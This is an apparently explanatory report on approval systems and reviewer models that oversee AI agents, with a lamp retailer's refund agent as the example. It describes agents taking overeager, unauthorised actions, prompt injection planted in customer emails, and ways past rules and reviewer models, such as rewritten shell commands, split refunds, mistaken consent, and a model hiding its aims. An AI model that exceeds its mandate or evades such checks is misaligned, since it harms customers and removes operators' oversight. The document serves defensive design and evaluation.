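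Anthropic does not let allow rules match on a single argument this way, because a call with one acceptable argument can still be unsafe. For example, a refund of 10 euros may be for the wrong order, and an email to Maria Keller may have the customer database attached. A call can run without review only if every argument that matters is acceptable, though a single bad argument is enough to refuse it.

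To limit amounts, the company can write a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs before each tool call. The hook can read the amount and refuse the call, force a question or let the call proceed. But it cannot override the deny and ask rules. If the company wants refunds under 20 euros to run without a question, it has to remove the ask rule for `create_refund` and have the hook force a question for larger amounts.

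The UK AI Security Institute's *Tool Approval* documents a more flexible design in Inspect, the institute's software for testing AI models. An Inspect policy is a chain of approvers, each responsible for certain tools. Unlike Claude Code, Inspect follows the order in which the author lists them:

```yaml
approvers:
  - name: lamps/refund_limit
    tools: "create_refund"
    ask_above: 20
    refuse_above: 100

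  - name: human
    tools: ["create_refund", "send_email"]

  - name: auto
    tools: ["find_customer", "search_mail"]
```

The company would write `refund_limit` itself as a short function. An approver can approve a call, change its arguments, reject it, end the run, or escalate, which passes the call to the next approver in the chain. In this policy, a refund of 15 euros runs immediately. Maria Keller's refund of 48 euros exceeds the first limit, so the function escalates it to a person, who decides. The function automatically rejects a refund of 4,800 euros.

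The function should read the currency as well, because 90 Kuwaiti dinars are worth far more than 90 euros. It would also need a running total to catch a large refund that the agent has split into small ones, a simple case of harmless calls adding up to harm.

Inspect can match arguments without a custom function, but it uses text patterns, which are easy to get wrong. A pattern for the number `10` does not match `10.0`. A tool name without an asterisk matches any name that begins with it, so the rule above that approves `search_mail` would also approve a tool called `search_mail_and_delete`.

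Shell commands are harder still, because the same command can be written in many ways. Anthropic gives the example of a rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub addresses. The rule doesn't match the same download if the agent puts an option before the address or stores the address in a variable. Office agents are easier to govern than coding agents in this respect. A refund tool, for example, has a separate field for the amount, which the payments server interprets in only one way. This advantage disappears when a tool accepts free text, such as a database query or the body of an email.

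### Calls that match no rule

Neither of the lamp company's policies has a rule for the calendar. If the agent calls the calendar tool `list_events`, Inspect rejects the call, as it does any call that no approver covers. Claude Code handles the call according to the session's permission mode. In manual mode it generally asks the user, and in auto mode it generally sends the call to a reviewer model. A third mode skips permission prompts, though deny rules still apply. Docker also uses a session-wide setting for calls that match no rule.

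An ask rule also requires someone to approve or deny the call. If a program runs Claude Code unattended without setting a mode, recent versions deny any call that needs approval unless the developer has supplied another way to approve it. Agents built on Anthropic's developer kit pass a call that matches an ask rule to a function written by the developer, which could send the request to an employee's phone.

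Refusing unknown tools is the safer default, and the problems it causes should be manageable for an agent with a narrow job. The lamp company needs four tools to handle a complaint. If the company forgets to allow one, the agent fails visibly and somebody adds the tool. If the company instead allows unknown tools by default, nobody notices that it forgot to block one until the agent uses it.

A default covers only the calls that the engine receives. Some model providers call remote tool servers themselves while the model is generating its answer, so Inspect cannot intervene. When an approval policy is active, Inspect stops with an error instead of passing such a server to the provider. The company can then route the calls through its own software, where the rules apply.

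### How reliable annotations are

Annotations could spare a company some of the work of sorting every tool by hand. According to Yao and colleagues, Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, skips its approval prompt if the annotations mark a tool as non-destructive and either read-only or closed to external systems. Docker also treats a read-only annotation as a reason to label a call "safe".

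Many tools have no annotations. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly sampled 400 servers from those in the official registry that people install through npm, a distribution service for JavaScript software. Of these, 195 started when Afsar launched them without credentials or repairs. They offered 2,766 tools, 58.8% of which had no annotations. Of the 194 servers that offered any tools, 72 had annotations on every tool and 122 had none. A missing annotation therefore reflects the server author's habits and is little evidence of what the tool does.

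Tools on popular servers are somewhat more likely to have annotations. Afsar found that 41.5% of tools lacked them in a hand-picked set of reference and community servers. The lamp company may see a similar rate if it uses well-known services, but it shouldn't assume so for a small supplier's server.

Trofimov and Novikov studied servers that companies host remotely, which Afsar's sample excludes. Of the 98,291 tools they collected from 4,838 servers, 74% had at least one annotation. This share depends on which servers researchers include. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools, all with every annotation filled in, and without that publisher the share falls to 52.8%. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) reports a much lower share, 325 of 1,856 tools, or 17.5%.

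The destructive label, which is the most relevant to approval, is rarer than these totals suggest. Whether a tool is destructive only matters if it changes something, so the label adds nothing to a tool already marked as read-only. Trofimov and Novikov found a meaningful value, either destructive or non-destructive, on 12.9% of tools, with 3.1% of tools marked as destructive. Both figures barely change when the dominant publisher is excluded.

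All three counts show only whether labels are present, not whether they are true. A cautious company can therefore tighten its rules when a server labels a tool destructive, but should not relax them when an unfamiliar server labels a tool read-only.

The company can then assign its own label to each tool it uses. The median server in Afsar's sample offered eight tools, so five services would have about 40, few enough for a person to label by hand. But one server in the sample offered 300. If a company uses a server that large, it can label the tools it needs and block the rest.

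### How many calls reach a person

OpenAI has published an example of how these layers reduce the number of questions. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, within the company. Their illustrative snapshot starts with 10,000 actions:

| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Proposed by the agent | 10,000 |
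| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| Went to a reviewer model | 720 |
| Approved by the reviewer model | 713 |
| Denied by the reviewer model | 7 |
| Stopped and went to the user | 3 |

After the other four denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. Without the reviewer model, all 720 actions outside the sandbox would have interrupted the user. Some users had avoided such interruptions by allowing every command that begins with `python`.

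Trębacz and colleagues caution that the ratios depend on the use case, the environment and how the sandbox is configured. The sandbox removes 92.8% of the actions before anyone has to judge them. The count of three remaining questions doesn't show how many dangerous actions the reviewer model approved by mistake.

To illustrate the effect on staff time at a larger scale, suppose that a large company's agents make 100,000 calls a day and that a person needs 20 seconds to review each one.

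| Calls that a person reviews | Calls a day | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | 100,000 | 556 hours |
| 7.2%, the share outside OpenAI's sandbox | 7,200 | 40 hours |
| 0.03%, the share that reached OpenAI's users | 30 | 10 minutes |

Reviewing every call would take about 70 people eight hours each. A sandbox alone would reduce that to five people, and with a reviewer model as well, one person could do the work in minutes.

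These savings shrink when most actions leave the sandbox, as an office agent's do. If 90% of the calls went to outside services and there were no reviewer model, people would have to review 90,000 calls a day, which would take 500 hours. A reviewer model would handle those 90,000 calls, instead of 7,200. If it passed on the same fraction as in OpenAI's snapshot, 3 in every 720, people would receive 375 questions a day and spend about two hours answering them. However, that fraction comes from coding. If payments and emails were harder for the model to judge and it passed on 5% of calls, people would receive 4,500 questions and spend 25 hours answering them.

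A company might instead send only irreversible actions to a person. At the 0.8% rate in Anthropic's sample, people would review 800 calls a day, which would take about four and a half hours. But two of the four calls in Maria Keller's case, the refund and the reply, are hard to undo. If half of all calls were like these, people would have 50,000 to review each day, which would take 278 hours.

Rules that check each call's arguments can reduce this number. The company could automatically allow replies to the address in a customer's record and refunds of up to 20 euros, and require a person's approval for the rest. If those rules covered nine in ten of the 50,000 calls, 5,000 would remain, or 28 hours of review. At the lamp company, with perhaps 1,000 calls a day in total, the same proportions would leave 50 calls to approve, or about 17 minutes of review. The other 450 refunds and replies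 would run without review. The rules could confirm that each address belonged to a customer, but not that the agent had picked the right Maria Keller.

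## Review of each action by a second model

A reviewer model receives the employee's instruction along with the proposed tool call and judges whether the call follows from the instruction. A rule can check that a refund is small and goes to a known customer, but it cannot work out what the employee wanted. However, the model's judgments are somewhat less predictable than a rule's.

The makers of three coding agents have publicly described their reviewer models. The feature is called auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in both OpenAI's Codex and Cursor. Auto mode is the best documented. Anthropic published its original design on 25 March 2026 and has since changed several parts of it.

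### Which calls auto mode reviews

Auto mode first checks each call against the user's allow, ask and deny rules, and a matching rule normally decides the outcome. If no rule does, the program approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working folder, with a few exceptions for sensitive files, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. All other calls, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services, go to the reviewer model. An office agent edits few local files and uses outside services to issue refunds and send emails, so most of those refunds and emails would go to the reviewer unless the company had written rules for them.

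These exemptions save a model call on each routine step, but the reviewer cannot stop an exempt action. An allow rule for every Python script, for example, would exempt some of the most dangerous commands. Auto mode therefore suspends allow rules that effectively permit any code to run, and restores them when the user leaves the mode. Anthropic acknowledges that any list of such rules will be incomplete. The documented list covers shells, script interpreters, package managers and subagents, but not outside services, so the lamp company's broad allow rule for the payments server would apparently stay in force.

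The company can also require a person's approval for some calls. An ask rule still produces a prompt in auto mode, and an administrator can require a prompt for particular tools on a connected service. The reviewer never receives those calls, so it cannot approve them by mistake.

### A fast filter and a reasoning stage

The reviewer works in two stages. First, a fast filter reads the conversation and the proposed call and outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. The call runs unless the filter flags it, in which case the model reads the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Only the final instruction differs, so the system can reuse most of the computation from the filter.

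A single stage would have to be either quick and crude or careful and expensive on every call. With two stages, Anthropic pays for reasoning only on the calls that the filter flags as suspicious. However, the reasoning stage can't catch harmful calls that the filter has allowed, because it never receives them. It can only release flagged calls, and it releases some that were flagged correctly along with most of the false alarms.

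The reviewer can be a different model from the one that runs the agent. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March, and the later documentation gives Sonnet 5 as the default, whichever model the user has chosen for the agent.

### What the reviewer reads

Auto mode removes the agent's own prose from the reviewer's input so that the agent's justifications cannot influence the review. For example, an agent might write that the user had implicitly approved a deletion, and the reviewer might accept that claim. Auto mode also removes the results that tools return, because outsiders' text enters the conversation through them. If the complaint email contains a hidden instruction to refund 4,800 euros, the reviewer receives only the employee's request about a broken lamp and the proposed refund, which looks far too large.

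The drawback is that the reviewer often cannot tell where a value came from. Anthropic's example is an agent that cancels "job abc123" when the user never mentioned that name. The agent may have found the name through a proper lookup or made it up, and the reviewer cannot tell which. The lamp company has the same problem with order 88317, because the number came from a customer lookup whose result the reviewer doesn't receive. The reviewer can therefore recognise a second, unrequested refund, but not a refund to the wrong Maria Keller.

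The employee can supply the missing fact by putting the order number in the instruction, which the reviewer reads. Alternatively, the company can write a hook that attaches a note for the reviewer to the lookup's result, such as "Order 88317: Maria Keller, one lamp, 48 euros". The reviewer treats such notes as information from the application, so the hook should copy only fields from the company's own records. If it copied the text of the complaint, outsiders could get their own text to the reviewer, which auto mode otherwise prevents.

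After testing several combinations of input, Anthropic chose to give the reviewer the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript is harder to read and gives the agent's framing more influence. A reviewer that read only the tool calls missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for. Later versions also include the project's file of standing instructions and omit tool calls that only read or search.

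### How the reviewer decides what the user authorised

The reviewer follows a policy written in ordinary language. The standard policy has more than twenty block rules, covering such things as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, and disabling logs. A company can add its own rules and describe which services it trusts. The lamp company might write:

```json
{
  "autoMode": {
    "environment": ["$defaults",
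      "Organization: a lamp retailer. The agent answers customer mail."],
    "soft_deny": ["$defaults",
      "Never refund an order that the employee has not identified."],
    "hard_deny": ["$defaults",
      "Never send one customer's records to another customer."]
  }
}
```

According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, a hard block applies whatever the user says, but a soft block can be overridden by a listed exception or by a message in which the user directly and specifically describes the action. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code, but "clean up the repo" does not. Anthropic's own rules stay in a list only if the company includes the word `$defaults`.

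Prose rules can express distinctions that a text pattern cannot, such as whether the employee has identified an order. But an exception added by one employee can override a prose rule that the company set as a soft block, so Anthropic recommends an ordinary deny rule for anything that must never run.

Users can also set limits in conversation. If the employee types, "Don't send anything until I've read it," the reviewer blocks outgoing mail until she lifts the restriction herself. The reviewer rereads the conversation each time it checks an action, so the restriction can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation to save space.

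### Incoming text and work passed between agents

Since the reviewer doesn't read tool results, auto mode relies on a separate scan to detect prompt injection in them. When the scan finds suspicious text, it adds a warning to the result but still passes the result on. The agent can therefore still use an honest complaint that looks suspicious, but a malicious one also reaches it. To succeed, an attack has to influence the agent despite any warning and produce a call that looks acceptable to the reviewer, which hasn't read the planted text. That is harder than defeating either check alone, although a call that closely resembles the user's request could still get through.

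A different problem arises when an agent delegates part of a job to a subagent, another agent that works under its instructions. Suppose the employee asks the office agent to answer Maria Keller, and the office agent tells a subagent to "refund everyone who complained this week". In the subagent's conversation, that instruction appears where the user's message would normally be, so every refund looks authorised. Auto mode therefore reviews the task when the agent delegates it, while the reviewer can still compare it with what the employee typed. Versions of Claude Code before 2.1.178 lacked this check, according to the Anthropic documentation.

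The reviewer also checks each of the subagent's actions as it happens, then examines the full list at the end in case something the subagent read has misled it. If the final check finds a problem, auto mode attaches a warning to the subagent's results instead of discarding them, which saves useful work. For an agent that uses outside services, though, the warning may come too late, because any emails have already been sent. More recent versions of auto mode also review messages that agents send to one another while they work.

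### What happens after a block

When the reviewer blocks a call, the agent receives a denial instead of a result, along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. If the reviewer blocked the reply to Maria Keller, the agent could save it as a draft for the employee to send. A mistaken block then requires one more attempt but doesn't stop the job.

The original design also gave the agent the reason for the denial. In most sessions since version 2.1.208, the agent gets only the words "Blocked by classifier", because the reviewer now scores each action on a severity scale and doesn't write an explanation. The agent therefore has less information when it looks for an alternative, as does an employee who wants to know which rule to adjust.

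After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If the user approves the action, auto mode resumes. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, so a limit on the total is also needed. Unattended runs have no user to ask, and in March, Anthropic ended them when they reached a limit. In the later documentation, the blocked action doesn't run but the agent keeps working. An overnight job can then finish its other tasks, but nobody learns about the repeated blocks until someone reads the log.

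### How Codex and Cursor differ

A Codex agent can act without review inside its sandbox. When it needs to do something the sandbox forbids, a second Codex agent decides whether to allow it. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise have gone to a person. This keeps the number of reviews low, but the reviewer cannot prevent harm done inside the sandbox.

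The Codex reviewer checks calls to outside tools if the tool's annotations or the user's settings require approval. A refund tool falsely labeled read-only could run without an approval prompt or a review, so the lamp company should itself require approval for any tool that moves money.

OpenAI also gives its reviewer more to read, typically including the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results but not its hidden reasoning. The reviewer can run its own read-only checks. It could therefore confirm that the customer lookup returned order 88317 for Maria Keller, which auto mode's reviewer cannot do by default, but it might also read the stranger's email. Anthropic found that less input works better, but that may not hold for a different model with different instructions, and neither company has published a test that isolates the effect of this choice on the other's product.

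When the reviewer denies an action, Codex gives the agent the reviewer's explanation and tells it to continue only with a materially safer alternative. Trębacz and colleagues report that in OpenAI's internal use, the agent found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials. Codex interrupts the agent after three consecutive denials or ten in the last 50 reviews. A user can approve one retry of the exact denied action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can still refuse it.

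Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, give the example of the command `python script.py`, which may be harmless or destructive depending on what the script contains. They chose a small model for speed, but found that models with less reasoning were not always faster, because a model that had trouble applying the policy could take longer to reach a worse answer. The equivalent for an office agent would be looking up the order in the payments service, for which the company would have to give the reviewer its own read-only access.

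| | Auto mode | Codex Auto-review | Cursor Auto-review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Calls that no rule or exemption has settled | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary, and tool calls that need approval | Actions that allow rules and sandboxing do not cover |
| Agent's own messages | Removed | Visible messages included | Not specified |
| Tool results | Removed, apart from notes added by a hook | Relevant ones included | Not specified, but the reviewer can read files |
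| What the agent gets after a block | A denial, usually without a reason | An explanation | An explanation |

Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats in this mode have at least one interruption. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because one chat can contain many actions and the agent often finds another way to proceed after a block. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen around 40% of actions blocked. Gomes and McPeak don't report how often the reviewer misses dangerous actions, so the share it stops is unknown.

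Cursor's developers built their tests from about 12 hours of internal sessions, which they reduced to 6,122 labelled examples. They added synthetic cases, such as reading secrets and touching production data. They also ran the same case repeatedly. If the reviewer allowed it six times and blocked it four, they usually took this as a sign that the policy was too vague. The lamp company could test its own rules the same way before relying on them.

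### The first accuracy tests of auto mode

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions and published the results in March 2026. The reviewer has changed since, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but no later test separates the two stages as clearly.

| Test set | What Anthropic measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
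| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft | Dangerous actions missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage cut false blocks to about a twentieth, while the miss rate on overeager actions more than doubled. Anthropic called the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because those actions came from real sessions. With only 52 actions, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

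### Why most blocks are mistakes

A reviewer with a false-block rate of 0.4% may still be wrong about many of the actions it blocks if few of the actions it reviews are dangerous.

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. With a miss rate of 17%, the reviewer catches about 8 and misses about 2. It also blocks 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. Of the 48 blocks, only 8 are correct, or roughly one in six. The table repeats the calculation for lower and higher rates of dangerous actions.

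| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 40 | 2% |
| 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The fast filter alone would catch about 9 of the 10 dangerous actions but block around 850 harmless ones, so only one block in about 90 would be correct. Adding the reasoning stage lets one more dangerous action through but avoids about 800 interruptions.

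The calculation also shows why a blocked agent should try again before anyone prompts an employee. If every block led to a prompt, about five in six prompts would concern harmless actions, and the employee would have good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. When dangerous actions are rare, it is normal for most of the blocks in a company's log to look unnecessary, so the company cannot conclude from this that its reviewer works badly.

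The lamp company doesn't know its own error rates. The false-block rate comes from coding by Anthropic's employees, which is mostly ordinary development work, and the reviewer may wrongly block emails to strangers more often. To estimate its own rates, the company could have someone label a sample of blocked calls and a sample of allowed calls. The allowed sample needs to be much larger, because at a rate of 2 missed actions in 10,000, a few hundred calls would probably contain none.

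### OpenAI's figures

Trębacz and colleagues published OpenAI's results for Codex Auto-review in April 2026. On real requests from within the company, the reviewer approved 99.1% of actions that needed review. OpenAI tested safety mostly on synthetic cases because its ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions. It reported recall, the share of dangerous cases that the reviewer denies (100% minus the miss rate).

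The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of prompt-injection cases involving remote code, stolen secrets or uploads to outside addresses. The denial rate for prompt injection fell to 90.2% when the cases also included destructive deletions and data tampering, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. On the hard version of the MonitoringBench test set, the reviewer's recall was 96.1%. A run counts as a success there if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, which is easier than catching a particular action before it does damage.

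The miss rates on overeager actions, 9.7% for OpenAI's reviewer and 17% for Anthropic's, are not directly comparable because OpenAI generated its cases, while Anthropic collected its cases from real sessions. The 99.1% approval rate does not imply a false-block rate of 0.9%, because some of the denied requests may have been dangerous.

### Mistaking related consent for authorisation

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, the reviewer relied on the user's earlier approval of a similar action. The reviewer did not check whether the apparent approval covered everything the action would affect.

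This error is at least as easy to make with office instructions. If the employee writes, "Sort out Maria Keller's complaint," a refund for the broken lamp seems to be within the request. A refund for the whole order, including three lamps that arrived intact, relates to the same complaint but goes further. Even if the employee approved a refund for another customer an hour earlier, that doesn't establish whether this one is authorized.

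*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines the user's "effective mandate" as what a reasonable user would understand themselves to have authorised, and separately scores how far the agent exceeded it and how serious the consequences were. A reviewer that checks only whether an action looks related to the request does not judge how far the action exceeds the mandate. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no fix whose benefit outweighed the other errors it introduced.

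Vague instructions make review harder because the agent takes more overeager actions and the reviewer has less to compare them with. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) found that removing the statement of what the user had authorised raised the share of overeager runs by 12 to 17 percentage points for every underlying model it compared.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on this kind of request in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 prompts for software operations tasks that made the user's aim clear but left the target, extent or risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions it should have blocked, partly because 37% of all actions that changed something belonged to a category that skips the reviewer. Among the 160 actions the reviewer did examine, it still missed 70% of the dangerous ones and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

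Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous requests, which are less common in ordinary work. They also tested the version available in early April. Still, the difference shows how much a miss rate depends on the way people phrase their requests. A specific request such as "Refund 48 euros on order 88317 for the broken lamp" takes the employee a few seconds longer to type and leaves the reviewer much less to infer.

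### Later tests of auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported several newer tests. Anthropic ran some and had outside companies run others.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared the successful ones with Anthropic, which improved the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then retested the reviewer on attacks it had withheld from Anthropic. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and withheld attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

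The withheld attacks are the better evidence because Anthropic could not have tuned the reviewer to them. If their miss rate had also started at 12%, the changes would have lowered it to about 8%, so the improvement does not seem limited to the attacks Anthropic had studied. However, Apollo designed all the attacks to defeat the reviewer, and Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate in normal use.

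Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which planted text is meant to cause harm such as data theft, financial fraud or phishing, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The agents operated a web browser through MCP tools, which makes this test closer to office work than most of the others.

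The result is weaker evidence for auto mode than it first appears. Even with all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the reviewer had little to catch. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, rather than against auto mode. Ten runs of one scenario are not ten independent tests, so zero in 720 is weaker evidence about a new kind of attack than 720 independent tests would be. The developer Simon Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation.

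In the same test, review made a clearer difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which was easier to mislead. With full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 5.83% with Auto-review, so review stopped roughly seven in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review the week before publication, and that the test left out the safeguards in both companies' browser products.

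Anthropic studied Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only sessions from users who allow such analysis. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

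These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't give the frequency of harm in all sessions. Users also chose their own mode, and those who approve actions manually may do so because their work is riskier, which would explain some of the difference. In a more controlled comparison, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to 1,053 human testers.

### Judging a call by its text or by its effects

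Every reviewer described so far decides before the action happens, so it can miss effects that only appear when the action runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks a coding agent to remove some temporary files and the agent proposes the standard command. In one project the command deletes only temporary files, but in another, someone has written the build instructions so that the same command deletes the source code. A reviewer that reads only the request and the command can't distinguish the two cases because its input is identical in both.

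Caper is a system that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, records what the command does, and gives the reviewer a short report. If the reviewer refuses the command, Caper restores the earlier state. Its developers tested it on 102 tasks in which a tool contained hidden destructive code. Each task had a harmless version with the same request and command.

In Claude Code, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with auto mode's own reviewer design, compared with 6.9% with Caper. Both reviewers ran on an OpenAI model, so the result compares the designs and does not measure Anthropic's shipped product. When the reviewer received a model's predictions of the effects instead of the observed effects, harm fell to 3.9%, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins, up from 1.0%.

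Tool servers create the same difficulty, since a call to `create_refund` runs code that the reviewer has never read. Caper's solution doesn't work here, because it can undo changes only inside its own isolated copy. It therefore blocks network access while it tests a command, and nobody can try out a real refund and then restore the previous state. The lamp company would need a payments service that offers a preview of the customer's name, the amount and the remaining balance without moving the money. Even then, the reviewer would be relying on the service to do what its preview described.

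### What the makers do not promise

Anthropic and OpenAI both tell users not to treat these reviewers as guarantees. Anthropic's documentation warns that its auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations. The company still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In March, it described auto mode as a clear improvement for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

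Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated tests found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer into approving actions. They were fixing these cases but did not expect this kind of system ever to give firm guarantees. They also warn that the reviewer does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look ordinary or cause harm inside the sandbox. The lamp company therefore has reason to keep the hard limits on refunds in the payments service even if a reviewer model checks every call.

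### Auto mode outside Claude Code

Auto mode became the default for Claude Code users on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and from version 2.1.283 interactive terminal sessions start in it on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default.

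On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting the following week. In auto mode, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude looks for another route when an action is blocked. The announcement appears at the top of the August article, with a note that the article's data are specifically for Claude Code. The miss rates and the comparison with manual approval therefore come from coding sessions, but the new default also covers people who work mainly with mail, documents and business records.

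That difference could make the reviewer more or less accurate. Refunds and emails should be easier to judge than shell commands because their arguments are clearer. But the reviewer can do less to check the facts behind them, and the standard block rules largely concern code and servers. An action it wrongly allows is also harder to undo. Anthropic could measure the effect on accuracy by running a test on office tasks like the one it ran on coding tasks.

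Some requests still go to a person. According to Anthropic's *Claude for Chrome permissions guide*, certain browser actions, such as granting authorisations, require the user's explicit permission in every mode. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's application for longer office tasks, has a mode called "Automatically approve". According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, administrators can remove this mode or stop new tasks from starting in it, and most new tasks on Enterprise plans still start with manual approval.

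A separate Cowork setting controls whether employees can permanently approve tools that change data in connected services. It is off by default, so employees must approve these tools again for each task. Read-only tools are exempt if the service has labelled them as such, but most custom connectors have no labels, so Cowork requires approval for all their tools, including simple lookups.

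## Approval by a person

If a rule, a gateway or the payments server requires approval for the 48-euro refund, an employee of the lamp company has to decide. Most agent frameworks can pause for that decision. *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026) shows that in OpenAI's developer kit, a single setting on a tool pauses the run whenever the model calls that tool. Holloran, a software developer, considers the pause easy and thinks it is harder to decide what the employee sees and what the software does between her answer and the refund.

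### From the pause to the refund

The employee may answer hours later, so the application has to save the run and reload it when the decision arrives. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes an approval step that can wait for months without keeping the agent running. Cloudflare also covers agents that write a short program to call several tools. When a call needs approval, the system records the call and its arguments. After approval, it runs the same program again, taking the results of finished calls from a log. Without the log, the program would repeat calls it had already finished, such as issuing a refund.

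The employee then needs to see the call. Holloran advises against showing her the agent's own explanation, because the same model wrote it and text planted in a support ticket could have influenced both. The company's code should instead look up the order and work out the effect. An employee would probably notice a refund of 940 dollars on a 94-dollar order at once, but "I'm processing the customer's refund" hides the mismatch. For Maria Keller, the stored approval might look like this:

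```json
{
  "call_id": "call_7f3a",
  "tool": "create_refund",
  "arguments": {"order_id": "88317", "amount": 48.00, "currency": "EUR"},
  "effect": "Refund 48.00 of 48.00 EUR to Maria Keller",
  "preconditions": {"already_refunded": 0.00},
  "digest": "b21...",
  "approver": "j.brandt",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-04T10:15:00+01:00",
  "single_use_code": "9e04..."
}
```

The approver's name has to come from a login. She also needs permission to make the refund herself. Otherwise, a junior employee could use the agent to issue refunds that the payments service would block if she tried to make them directly. Holloran recommends checking this permission again when the refund runs, because her role may have changed since she approved it. For sensitive actions, a company can require two people to approve, and Cloudflare's sample code rejects a second approval from the same person.

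The digest is a short fingerprint computed from the exact content of the request. UT Austin's lecture *Authorization you build* uses one to tie an approval to a single effect. If the agent changes the amount or the order number after the employee approves the request, the fingerprint no longer matches and the software refuses the call. The single-use code stops a double click or a network retry from issuing a second refund.

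In the UT Austin example, an approval expires 15 minutes after it is given. Cloudflare's sample waits up to seven days for an answer to a request, sending a reminder after four hours and escalating to a manager after a day. A system can use both limits, since one applies after approval and the other before it.

Just before issuing the refund, the software checks the preconditions again. If a colleague has refunded the order in the meantime, the software stops and prepares a new request. According to the lecture, the software also should not assume consent when an approver is unavailable.

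If the employee refuses, the agent needs a short reason, such as "amount exceeds order total", so that it can correct the call or explain the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends letting users distinguish between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. Suppose the lamp company replaces broken lamps instead of refunding them. An agent that receives a refusal without a reason might next propose a refund of 40 euros, and the employee would have to refuse again.

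### Approving a call, a period, a correction or a plan

The employee can approve more or less than the single call in front of her:

| Form of approval | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One call | This refund of 48 euros | One question for every call |
| Time-limited grant | Refunds of up to 30 euros until noon | Nobody sees the individual calls |
| Edited arguments | A refund of 24 euros instead of 48 | The rest of the task may still assume 48 |
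| Whole plan | Refund the lamp, then send this reply | The steps may change after approval |

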